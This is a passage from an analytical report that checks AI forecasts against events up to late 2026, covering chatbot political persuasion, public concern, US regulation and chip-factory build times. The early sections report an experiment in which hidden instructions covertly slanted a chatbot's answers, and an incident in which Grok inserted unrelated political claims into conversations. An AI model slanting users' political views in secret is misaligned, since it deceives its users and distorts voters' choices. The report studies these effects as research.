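Rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that share estimates what it would have been if everyone had received one:

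0.05 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.1 points

That is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Limited reach therefore reduces the effect by a factor of about two, and the weakness of a passing remark reduces it by a factor of about five. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These results suggest that forecasters were mostly right about AI's power to persuade but overestimated how much AI persuasion would reach voters. The experiment may have made persuasion easier than usual, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. But the hidden instructions were deliberately mild, and a company could train a bias into a model instead of adding a few lines of instructions.

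### From one conversation to an electorate

Outside experiments, people talk to AI about politics only if they choose to. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The first share rose to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most of these people wanted information, but those asking about judges and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding. The Massachusetts result suggests that AI is also most persuasive in these less familiar contests.

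Campaigns can start the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaign methods, but that ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

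Opponents can also counter a political chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that warning participants that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If both sides run equally good chatbots and reach similar voters, much of the remaining effect will cancel out.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose that a chatbot moves support for a candidate by 4 points on a 100-point scale, a third of that lasts until the election, and 2% of voters have the conversation. The change in average support across the electorate is:

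4 × ⅓ × 0.02 ≈ 0.027 points

Even this figure doesn't measure a change in votes. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for someone else, and few voters are close enough to the middle for 4 points to matter. If the figure translated directly into votes, 0.027% of six million voters would be about 1,600 people. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but very few important elections are that close.

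Changing the assumptions shows what would make the effect large:

| Case | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Voters reached | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 points | one third | 2% | 0.03 points |
| Much more persuasive AI | 16 points | one third | 2% | 0.11 points |
| Most voters reached | 4 points | one third | 60% | 0.8 points |
| Both changes | 16 points | one third | 60% | 3.2 points |

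The 16-point shift is close to the maximum that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025. A shift of that size makes the effect four times as large, whereas reaching most voters makes it 30 times as large. Anyone forecasting whether AI will affect an election should therefore first ask how many voters will talk with it about politics.

### A slightly slanted assistant

An assistant that most voters use every day would remove the problem of reach, and small effects might add up. Suppose that each day's use moves a person's opinion by d points, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives to the next day. The total then levels off at:

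d ÷ (1 − r)

If a third of an effect survives for 30 days, r, the share that remains from one day to the next, is about 0.964. A daily push of only 0.1 points would then eventually move each user by about 2.8 points. If 60% of voters used the assistant, average opinion would move by about 1.7 points, roughly 60 times as much as in the original example. The total could be higher, since the follow-up after 5 to 10 months suggests that the last part of an effect fades more slowly.

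This assumes that the hundredth push works as well as the first, that every push is in the same direction, and that nobody notices or responds. There is little evidence for any of this yet. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week, but each participant received only about two mentions of basic income in eight weeks, so the study didn't test daily influence.

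Current use is also lower than assumed. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Real assistants may also slant their answers in different directions for different people. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinions. If such a slant influences people, it would push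 Democrats and Republicans further apart but barely change the average opinion.

A company could use its chatbot to push all users toward the same political views, but it would risk getting caught. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. Outsiders could look for a milder bias by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions.

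### What these experiments can't test

None of the experiments recorded how people voted. They also mostly tested one topic at a time, so they can't show what happens when an assistant influences which topics people think about. Nor can they show what happens when people repeat its arguments to friends. If nearly everyone eventually uses the same few assistants, researchers will struggle to find a comparable group of people who don't.

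AI could also harm democracy without persuading anyone to change their vote. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon, but worries that it will gradually erode trust in institutions. An experiment that measures opinions before and after a conversation would miss this.

Slow influence is the hardest to rule out. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment, but canceled it because the first effect was so small. Suppose an assistant moved its users' opinions by 0.1 points a month on a 100-point scale, and the shifts lasted. The total would be 6 points after five years, but only about 0.2 points after eight weeks, which is far too little to detect in an experiment with a margin of error of more than one point.

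## Public concern, law and government action

Even if AI never changes anyone's vote, people can start to worry about it, candidates can campaign on it, and governments can regulate AI companies or take control of them. Forecasters have predicted all of these reactions, but many of the dates they gave are still to come.

### What the forecasts said

Later summaries often make these forecasts sound more exact than they were, so the table gives the original wording. Aschenbrenner's forecast comes from "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

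| Source | Published | Wording | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | The US and China are "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs" | 2024 |
| AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | April 2025 | China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research" | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" | late 2026 |
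| AI 2027 | April 2025 | "20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country" | October 2027 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | The White House and the leading company form "a joint management committee of company and government representatives" | October 2027 |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project" | end of 2028 |

Only the forecasts about the chip battle and Chinese nationalization are fully due. The protest has until the end of December 2026.

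### Export controls

The US government restricted chip exports sooner than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast predicted. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the restrictions from October 2022, when the government issued rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also applied outside the United States, which drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will.

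Kokotajlo's sentence describes how things stood in 2024 and doesn't say when the battle began. Read literally, it was correct, because the controls were in force that year. But his chapters on 2022 and 2023 don't mention any controls, so most readers took 2024 as the start. January 2024 was 29 months after he published the essay, and the real controls arrived after 14:

29 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.1

That is a pace multiplier of about 2, so the government moved at least twice as fast as he forecast. It acted about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when very few voters had used a chatbot. Officials were worried about China's military and technological power and didn't need public pressure to act.

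The government has since both tightened and loosened the policy. The first rules let Chinese companies use restricted chips in other countries, and the government later designed a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Framework, to stop this. The Trump administration dropped the framework and loosened some other controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the reaction of Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser: "This decision is nuts." But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a new American rule that again restricts Chinese use of chips abroad, by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. China has proposed controls of its own, on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks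 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026).

Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that the right policy depends largely on whether superintelligence is close. If they are right, anyone forecasting export controls also has to forecast what officials will believe about AI, and those beliefs can change with an election.

### Stated worry and salience

Asking people whether AI worries them gives very different results from asking what worries them most and counting how many mention AI.

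When pollsters ask about AI directly, most Americans express concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares that poll with four other surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all five.

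Gallup instead asks people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. The 2025 AI Digest survey used this measure of salience. The table shows some of the answers from Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), as percentages of adults.

| Problem | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
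| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Cost of living | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | under 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Computers or advancing technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a result under 0.5% means fewer than six named technology. Respondents could name more than one problem, and many did. The share naming technology stayed at 1% or less through September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

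Rounding hides the exact figures, but we can calculate the highest average they allow. Six of the seven months were below 0.5%, and April's figure must have been below 1.5% to round to 1%:

(6 × 0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.64%

The 2025 survey's official result was 0.625%, so salience in the first seven months of 2026 was at most very slightly higher and may well have been lower.

Some worry about AI could be hidden in other answers. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might name unemployment, but no more than 3% of respondents named it in any month. People whose electricity bills have risen because of data centers might name the cost of living, and the poll can't separate them from people angry about food prices. Even so, the difference between 64% and less than 1% is too large for such answers to explain most of it. A simpler explanation is that many people dislike how fast AI is developing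 but care more about other things.

To reach the 20% forecast in AI 2027, as many people would have to name AI as named immigration in February 2026. That is a large share, but public concern can change quickly. The share naming immigration rose ten points in a month, and the share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% to 8% in two months. In AI 2027, the rise follows a sudden event, when a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo warning that the leading company's newest AI may be working against the company. AI's flat share in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the forecast for October 2027, though it shows no sign of a rise beginning without such an event.

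AI 2027 also puts public approval of the leading company at 25% in July 2027, and disapproval at 60%. Current surveys suggest that AI 2027 was right to predict more disapproval than approval, but most of these surveys are about AI in general, and people often rate a company differently from its industry.

### The midterms and data centers

AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterms, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills they blamed on data centers.

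Kokotajlo had forecast that in 2024 there would be a "growing, bipartisan movement" of people worried about AI propaganda and online censorship. He was right that concern about AI would cross party lines but overestimated how much of it would be about propaganda. AI 2027 came closer by making jobs the main grievance, but neither scenario gave much attention to electricity bills.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the Gallup results, since an issue that fewer than one person in 100 puts first is unlikely to swing a national election.

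Data centers were the most likely exception. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to them would take the country "by storm" and sway certain midterm or governors' elections. Before the vote, its graders marked this partly right because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics of data centers had won primaries. If Transformer is right, the prediction overestimated the effect on races for Congress and governor. It could still count as right if "midterm" includes local races held the same day.

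Low national salience may also matter least in local politics. A new data center affects a particular town's land, water and power lines, and a few thousand angry residents can elect a county board that refuses permission, even though that many people would not show up in a national poll.

The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms, while groups that favor stricter safety rules did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because a group's record depends on which candidates it backed, and Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Politicians may still conclude that supporting regulation is politically safe or even helpful.

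### Promises, bills and binding rules

The federal government's most visible response so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI far beyond human ability, according to *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026).

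The accord is more specific than the general promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline hasn't passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep their promises.

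Congress hasn't passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
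| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for some of their models' unintended actions, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the joint committee in AI 2027 because it would put government staff inside the companies, though they would test models rather than help run the business. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until about July 2028, nine months after the committee appears in the scenario.

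Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong AI law more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In AI 2027, Congress issues its subpoenas in October 2027, so that date could turn out to be too late.

Some government action has opposed regulation. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. That December, Trump issued an order that used lawsuits and the threat of withholding funds to discourage such laws. The graders found no matching Supreme Court decision and marked the prediction partly right. The prediction overestimated how far the dispute would go within a year. All three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

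Kokotajlo's 2021 essay described American and other Western governments in 2026 as "gears-locked", with politicians too divided by propaganda to get much done. This is a fair description of Congress's record on AI, though propaganda is probably not the main reason. It fits the executive branch poorly. Without needing a vote in Congress, the executive branch introduced export controls in 2022, loosened them, tightened them again, and negotiated the accord. The essay's forecast of patchy rules on AI propaganda has held up in the United States, which still has no federal labeling law for AI-made campaign ads.

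### A government-run project

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project allows for several outcomes. He wrote that the project need not involve "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also wrote that the companies might "voluntarily" agree to merge, his quotation marks suggesting that they would have little choice.

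If any close relationship between the government and AI companies counts, the forecast is almost certain to come true. But elsewhere in the chapter he makes checkable predictions that the leading American companies will merge their efforts, Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location. None of this had happened by early December 2026. The companies that signed the accord still compete with one another, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

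*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It also credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea to a wide audience, so he may have made his own forecast more likely to come true. But the commission can't create such a project, and none of the three main bills would create one.

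Aschenbrenner expected the government to do little at first and then suddenly a great deal. He mainly compared this to early 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, shut down much of the country and spent more than 10% of GDP. He also cited the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

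These examples show that governments can change course quickly, but they also make the forecast hard to test before its deadline. Government inaction in 2026 is consistent both with the sudden change Aschenbrenner expects and with no change at all. People also tend to remember the threats that governments eventually took seriously, and Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how often experts warn of a danger and the government never responds on that scale.

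His forecast that the mood in Washington would become somber "around 26/27 or so" is already partly right. The accord and the bills suggest that officials are taking AI more seriously, though the accord leaves the companies in charge of their own research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar forecast about China with an earlier date. In AI 2027, China begins nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026 by making companies share information. Over the following year, the companies' best researchers merge into a single group led by one company. But in late 2026, Chinese companies were still releasing competing models under their own names, and the government's public plans were about legislation and safety standards (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, ifeng, November 2026). The scenario probably has the government taking control too early. However, outsiders might not know about an early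 agreement to share information, and the scenario doesn't complete the merger until about mid-2027.

### Did the public not care, or was it just late?

Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggested that this may be because technologists overrate the importance of their own field. The respondents may instead have been right about the public's reaction but expected it too soon, in which case it was premature to conclude after 2025 that forecasters exaggerate public concern.

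The Gallup results favor Epoch AI's explanation. Nine months after the date of the respondents' 2% forecast, the share naming technology was still no more than 1%, although the leading AI companies' revenue had more than tripled in that time. The AI 2027 team's August regrading also favors that explanation.

Politicians' behavior fits the other explanation better. The accord, the midterms and Transformer's comparison of the three bills all came within ten weeks. Anyone who predicted at the end of 2025 that AI would remain a minor subject in Washington would have been wrong within a year.

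There are reasons not to make too much of those ten weeks. Politicians take up many issues before an election, and some drop them afterwards. The autumn polls show widespread worry, but a single poll can't show that worry has risen. The accord is voluntary, and proposing a bill takes little effort. Gallup's September figure predates both the accord and the midterms, so it can't show whether either increased public concern.

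There is only limited evidence for the assumption behind both explanations, that governments act because the public is alarmed. The export controls came before most people had thought about AI, and the accord came while less than 2% of Americans considered technology the country's main problem. Officials can also respond to a foreign rival, to companies or to their own advisers. The level of public concern is therefore a poor basis for predicting that governments will do nothing or that they will pass laws soon.

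Most of the forecasts of government control over AI companies are undecided, as is the forecast of a 10,000-person protest. The protest would be a poor measure of public opinion, because 10,000 people is about one American in 34,000 and turnout would depend heavily on whether a union or another large organization bused people in.

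## How long chip factories take to build

Kokotajlo's best-known forecast about industry, in *What 2026 looks like*, was that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because companies would have had time to build "lots of new fabs." He also predicted that companies would use AI to design chips, which would save skilled labor and make it easier for newcomers to enter the business. He expected this effect to be "small but growing."

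He overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories (fabs). By the end of 2024, too few new fabs were making AI chips to ease the shortage. He published the essay in August 2021, which left companies 29 months before 2024 began and almost 41 before it ended. That is enough time to open a fab in some countries, but barely enough to bring one to full output.

### From decision to full output

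A chipmaker first has to decide that customers will want the chips. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes most of the world's advanced chips from other companies' designs. It starts planning with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Many companies also negotiate a subsidy, which can take longer than the building work. In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which offered money for American fabs. The White House finalized TSMC's $6.6 billion grant in November 2024, according to the Arizona Technology Council. TSMC's first Arizona fab began high-volume production that same quarter.

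Chip factories also need permits. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a White House report that air-quality permits can take 12–18 months for some large projects. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* explains that accepting federal money can also trigger an environmental review. The most detailed kind of review took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018 across projects of every kind, not just chip factories. Such a review can't have delayed the start of TSMC's work in Arizona, because the company broke ground there before the CHIPS Act passed.

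Builders next put up the shell, which houses the equipment and accounts for 20–40% of the cost of a new fab. The site has to be free of vibration. VerWey estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, and that the most advanced ones use as much electricity as 50,000 homes.

The clean room is inside the shell, and its filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Semiconductor Digest describes one of 430,000 square feet with 2,000 machines, which average 50 connections each for power, gases, chemicals and so on. Technicians must install and test all of these, about 100,000 in total. A machine for printing the finest patterns arrives in 40 freight containers.

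Engineers then run test wafers until enough of the chips work and customers approve them, a stage called qualification. After that, the fab ramps up to its planned output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that construction takes two to three years and the ramp another one to two. By his estimate, a new fab reaches full output three to five years after construction starts, not counting permits.

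### Build times by country

VerWey calculated how long 635 new fabs took from the start of construction to the start of production between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that fabs in the United States take 736 days to build, but that figure covers all of the Americas over three decades. The average build time for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days, about 30 months, in the 2010s. In China it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the country opened 95 new fabs, compared with America's 22.

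These averages are probably too low for planning purposes. They leave out the time spent getting permits and ramping up production. They also include only fabs that were producing by December 2020, so a project that started in 2017 and was delayed past that date isn't counted. However, VerWey also left out expansions of existing sites, which may go faster because the roads, power lines and trained staff are already there.

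An industry expert cited by Semiconductor Digest puts the time to build a chip factory, including design and permits, at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. One very large factory in Taiwan took about 20 months.

By these figures, a company that decided on an American fab in August 2021 would have started production in about October 2024 and reached full output in late 2025 or 2026. If it had matched the pace of the fast Taiwanese project, it would have started production in April 2023 and reached full output between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Kokotajlo's date was therefore plausible for fabs in East Asia, or for projects already under way when he wrote, but not for new projects in the United States.

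### Announced and actual dates

| Fab | First target for production | Later targets | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2028, then late 2027 | About a year late if the latest date holds |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | End of 2024 | None | Production since the end of 2024 |
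| Intel Ohio | 2025 | End of 2026, then 2030 or 2031 | Missed its first target by at least a year |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2025, then 2026 | Missed its first target by at least a year |

TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, planning to make 20,000 wafers a month there. Work began in April 2021, and TSMC (2022) celebrated the arrival of the first machines in December 2022. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 because the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. Gordon's *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (2023) reports that Liu was considering flying in engineers from Taiwan.

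High-volume production then began in the last quarter of 2024. In its annual report, TSMC describes this as "earlier than scheduled", which is true of the 2025 date. The fab also met its original target of 2024, but only because that target didn't specify a part of the year. Even so, it took at least 42 months from the start of construction, a year longer than the average for American fabs in the 2010s.

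TSMC had started building its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and expected production in 2026. By January 2025 the date had moved to 2028. A year later the company brought it forward to the second half of 2027, because customers wanted the chips sooner. That is still the target, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The building was complete by January 2026, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the machines would start to arrive only in the last quarter of the year. A count of finished buildings would therefore include this fab well over a year before its planned start of production.

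TSMC announced its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021 and met its target of starting production by the end of 2024. But this fab makes older types of chip, for products such as image sensors, so it added little to the supply of AI chips. TSMC now plans to make much more advanced chips at a second Kumamoto fab from 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

Intel and Samsung fell much further behind schedule. TrendForce attributes Samsung's first delay to the lack of a subsidy. Both companies also struggled to find customers for their most advanced manufacturing, and in February 2025 Intel said it was matching the pace of construction in Ohio to demand. Average build times would not have helped anyone predict these delays, because they only show how fast a company can build when it wants to.

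### Did seven fabs open, or none?

The 2025 grader of Kokotajlo's scenario found seven fabs on Wikipedia that had opened between 2022 and 2024. That is almost certainly too few for the whole world. VerWey's count of 635 fabs in 31 years averages about 20 a year, or 60 in three years, and China alone opened more than nine a year in the 2010s. Wikipedia's list probably leaves out many fabs that make ordinary chips.

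The grader's smaller figure, three fabs that could make chips relevant to AI, is more believable because few companies make such chips. It is also the better test of the forecast, because Kokotajlo was explaining how supply would catch up with demand, and most new fabs couldn't make the chips that AI companies were short of. If "lots of new fabs" meant fabs of any kind, the forecast would have been right in nearly any year.

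Collier was wrong when she told Kokotajlo that she didn't think any of the new fabs were in production in 2024. TSMC's first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto both started production that year. The Arizona fab could make AI chips, because its manufacturing process was in the same family as the one used for Nvidia's best processors at the time.

Her mistake makes little difference to the verdict, however. Suppose the Arizona fab started at the beginning of October and its output rose steadily to 20,000 wafers a month over a year. By the end of December it would have been making 5,000 a month, and its total for 2024 would have been:

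½ × 5,000 × 3 = 7,500 wafers

That is about 3% of what the fab could make in a full year.

### Two shortages with different causes

When Kokotajlo wrote, the world was short of ordinary chips. People working from home during the pandemic had bought more computers and other electronics. Carmakers had canceled chip orders early in 2020, and by the time car sales recovered, other customers had taken their place. Many of the missing chips were cheap, older types that control things like windows and power supplies.

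Most of this shortage ended in 2022 and 2023, sooner than Kokotajlo forecast. He wrote that supply would catch up "not because demand has slackened", but sales of phones and PCs fell, and companies that had stockpiled chips stopped ordering more. TSMC reported that its markets outside AI reached their low point and began a mild recovery only in 2025. Demand for most older types of chip was still "not that strong" in July 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

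The shortage of AI accelerators began in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and hasn't ended. Spare capacity for older chips does little to relieve it, because the machines that make chips that control car windows can't print the fine patterns an AI processor needs.

An accelerator also needs more than a processor. It needs high-bandwidth memory, which only three large companies supply, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor. Whichever of the three is scarcest sets the limit:

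accelerators = the smallest of (processors, sets of memory, packaging capacity)

If the industry can make 150,000 processors, memory for 120,000 accelerators, and packaging for 100,000, it can sell only 100,000 accelerators. A new fab that doubled the number of processors would not increase that total.

The scarcest part can also change within months. In January 2026, cloud companies told Wei that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. In July, he said packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed the prospect of a rival packaging technology taking some of the work. By that January, TSMC's first Arizona fab had been in volume production for over a year, but the company was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant there.

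The forecast that the shortage would ease came true for ordinary chips by 2024, but not for AI chips. Kokotajlo overestimated the effect of new fabs in both cases. The shortage of ordinary chips eased mostly because demand fell, and the new fabs came too late to ease the shortage of AI chips.

### A fab that opens on time and still comes too late

Even without delays, new fabs might not have ended the AI shortage. Suppose that in 2021 the industry can make 100,000 accelerators a year and customers want 125,000. Chipmakers order a fab that will make another 300,000 a year. It opens on schedule at the start of 2024 and, unrealistically, runs at full output from the first day, with enough memory and packaging for every processor.

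| Year | Capacity | Demand if it doubles yearly | Share of demand met | Demand if it grows 10% a year | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100,000 | 125,000 | 80% | 125,000 | 80% |
| 2022 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 40% | 137,500 | 73% |
| 2023 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 151,000 | 66% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 40% | 166,000 | 100% |

If demand doubles every year, customers are worse off in 2024 than at the start, even though capacity has quadrupled. To meet all the demand that year, chipmakers would have needed a fab three times as large. A forecaster could therefore predict the fab's opening date exactly and still be wrong about the shortage.

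If demand grows by 10% a year, the same fab leaves 58% of the industry's capacity idle in 2024. The chipmakers had to choose the fab's size in 2021, before they could know how fast demand would grow.

Doubling every year is faster than TSMC was planning for. In January 2026, it forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a little over 55% a year between 2024 and 2029. At 57%, revenue would rise by this much in the three years it can take to build a fab:

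1.57³ ≈ 3.9 times

By July, Wei was describing growth as "stronger than what we said before" but declined to give a new figure because it kept rising.

### AI and chip design

Kokotajlo accepts that he also overestimated how much AI would help design chips by 2024. The size of the error is hard to judge because he forecast only a small effect. His claim that companies would use AI for this was already true when he wrote. In June 2021, Google reported that AI could arrange the parts of its AI chips, though other researchers later disputed how much better the results were than those of existing software.

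Faster design wouldn't have eased the shortage much anyway. Wei estimates that customers need two to three years of preparation to make full use of a new manufacturing process. If AI halved that time, new chips would reach the market 12 to 18 months sooner, but the number of wafers would stay the same. Kokotajlo expected easier design to let more companies into the business. Those companies would compete for the same wafers, which could make the shortage worse.

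AI can also help inside a fab. Wei said in January 2026 that it had improved productivity at TSMC's fabs by 1% or 2%. That gain is valuable to a company with $122 billion in annual revenue, but it is far too small to replace new fabs when demand is growing by half or more every year.

### Why chipmakers hesitate to build

A fab costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy. In 2022 TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to cost about $40 billion and make just over 600,000 wafers a year. If it spread that cost over five years of full production, each wafer would have to cover:

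$40 billion ÷ (5 × 600,000) ≈ $13,300

If customers bought only half as many wafers, TSMC would have to charge about $26,700 per wafer to cover its costs, not counting materials and staff. Customers wouldn't pay twice as much during a glut, so the company would lose money.

When demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and in 2023 the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron each lost billions of dollars. They cut their investment just before AI companies began asking for far more memory. By July 2026, Wei was joking that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs).

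TSMC was cautious in the same period. Its capital spending totaled $167 billion from 2021 to 2025. It averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, fell to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, just as the AI boom was starting, and rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. New fabs take years to build and ramp up, so the lower spending in 2023 and 2024 probably helps explain why supply was so tight in 2026.

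TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, but that won't increase supply quickly either. When the plan was still $52–56 billion, Wei expected the money to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity arriving in 2028 and 2029. He also said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, because a mistake would be a disaster for the company.

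Customers' own forecasts can add up to more than the whole market. Wei believes that each customer tries to be honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth." If four chip designers each expect to win 40% of the same market, TSMC would have to build for 160% of it to meet all their requests. Wei therefore discounts the requests and checks how far the customers' data centers have progressed, to make sure his chips won't sit in a warehouse.

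Building too little is also risky. An analyst on the July call pointed out that a long shortage gives the market leader's customers a reason to look elsewhere, and Wei replied that he always considers competition. But a rival also needs about five years to prepare a technology and ramp it up, so TSMC may have time to correct an underestimate of demand, whereas it can't recover the money spent on a fab that nobody needs.

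### What makes some fabs faster

TSMC's Arizona fabs are the only ones in the table that have moved ahead of any of their schedules, and both did so against a revised date. The first began production a little before its revised target of 2025. The second is now due in late 2027 instead of 2028, but TSMC first promised it for 2026.

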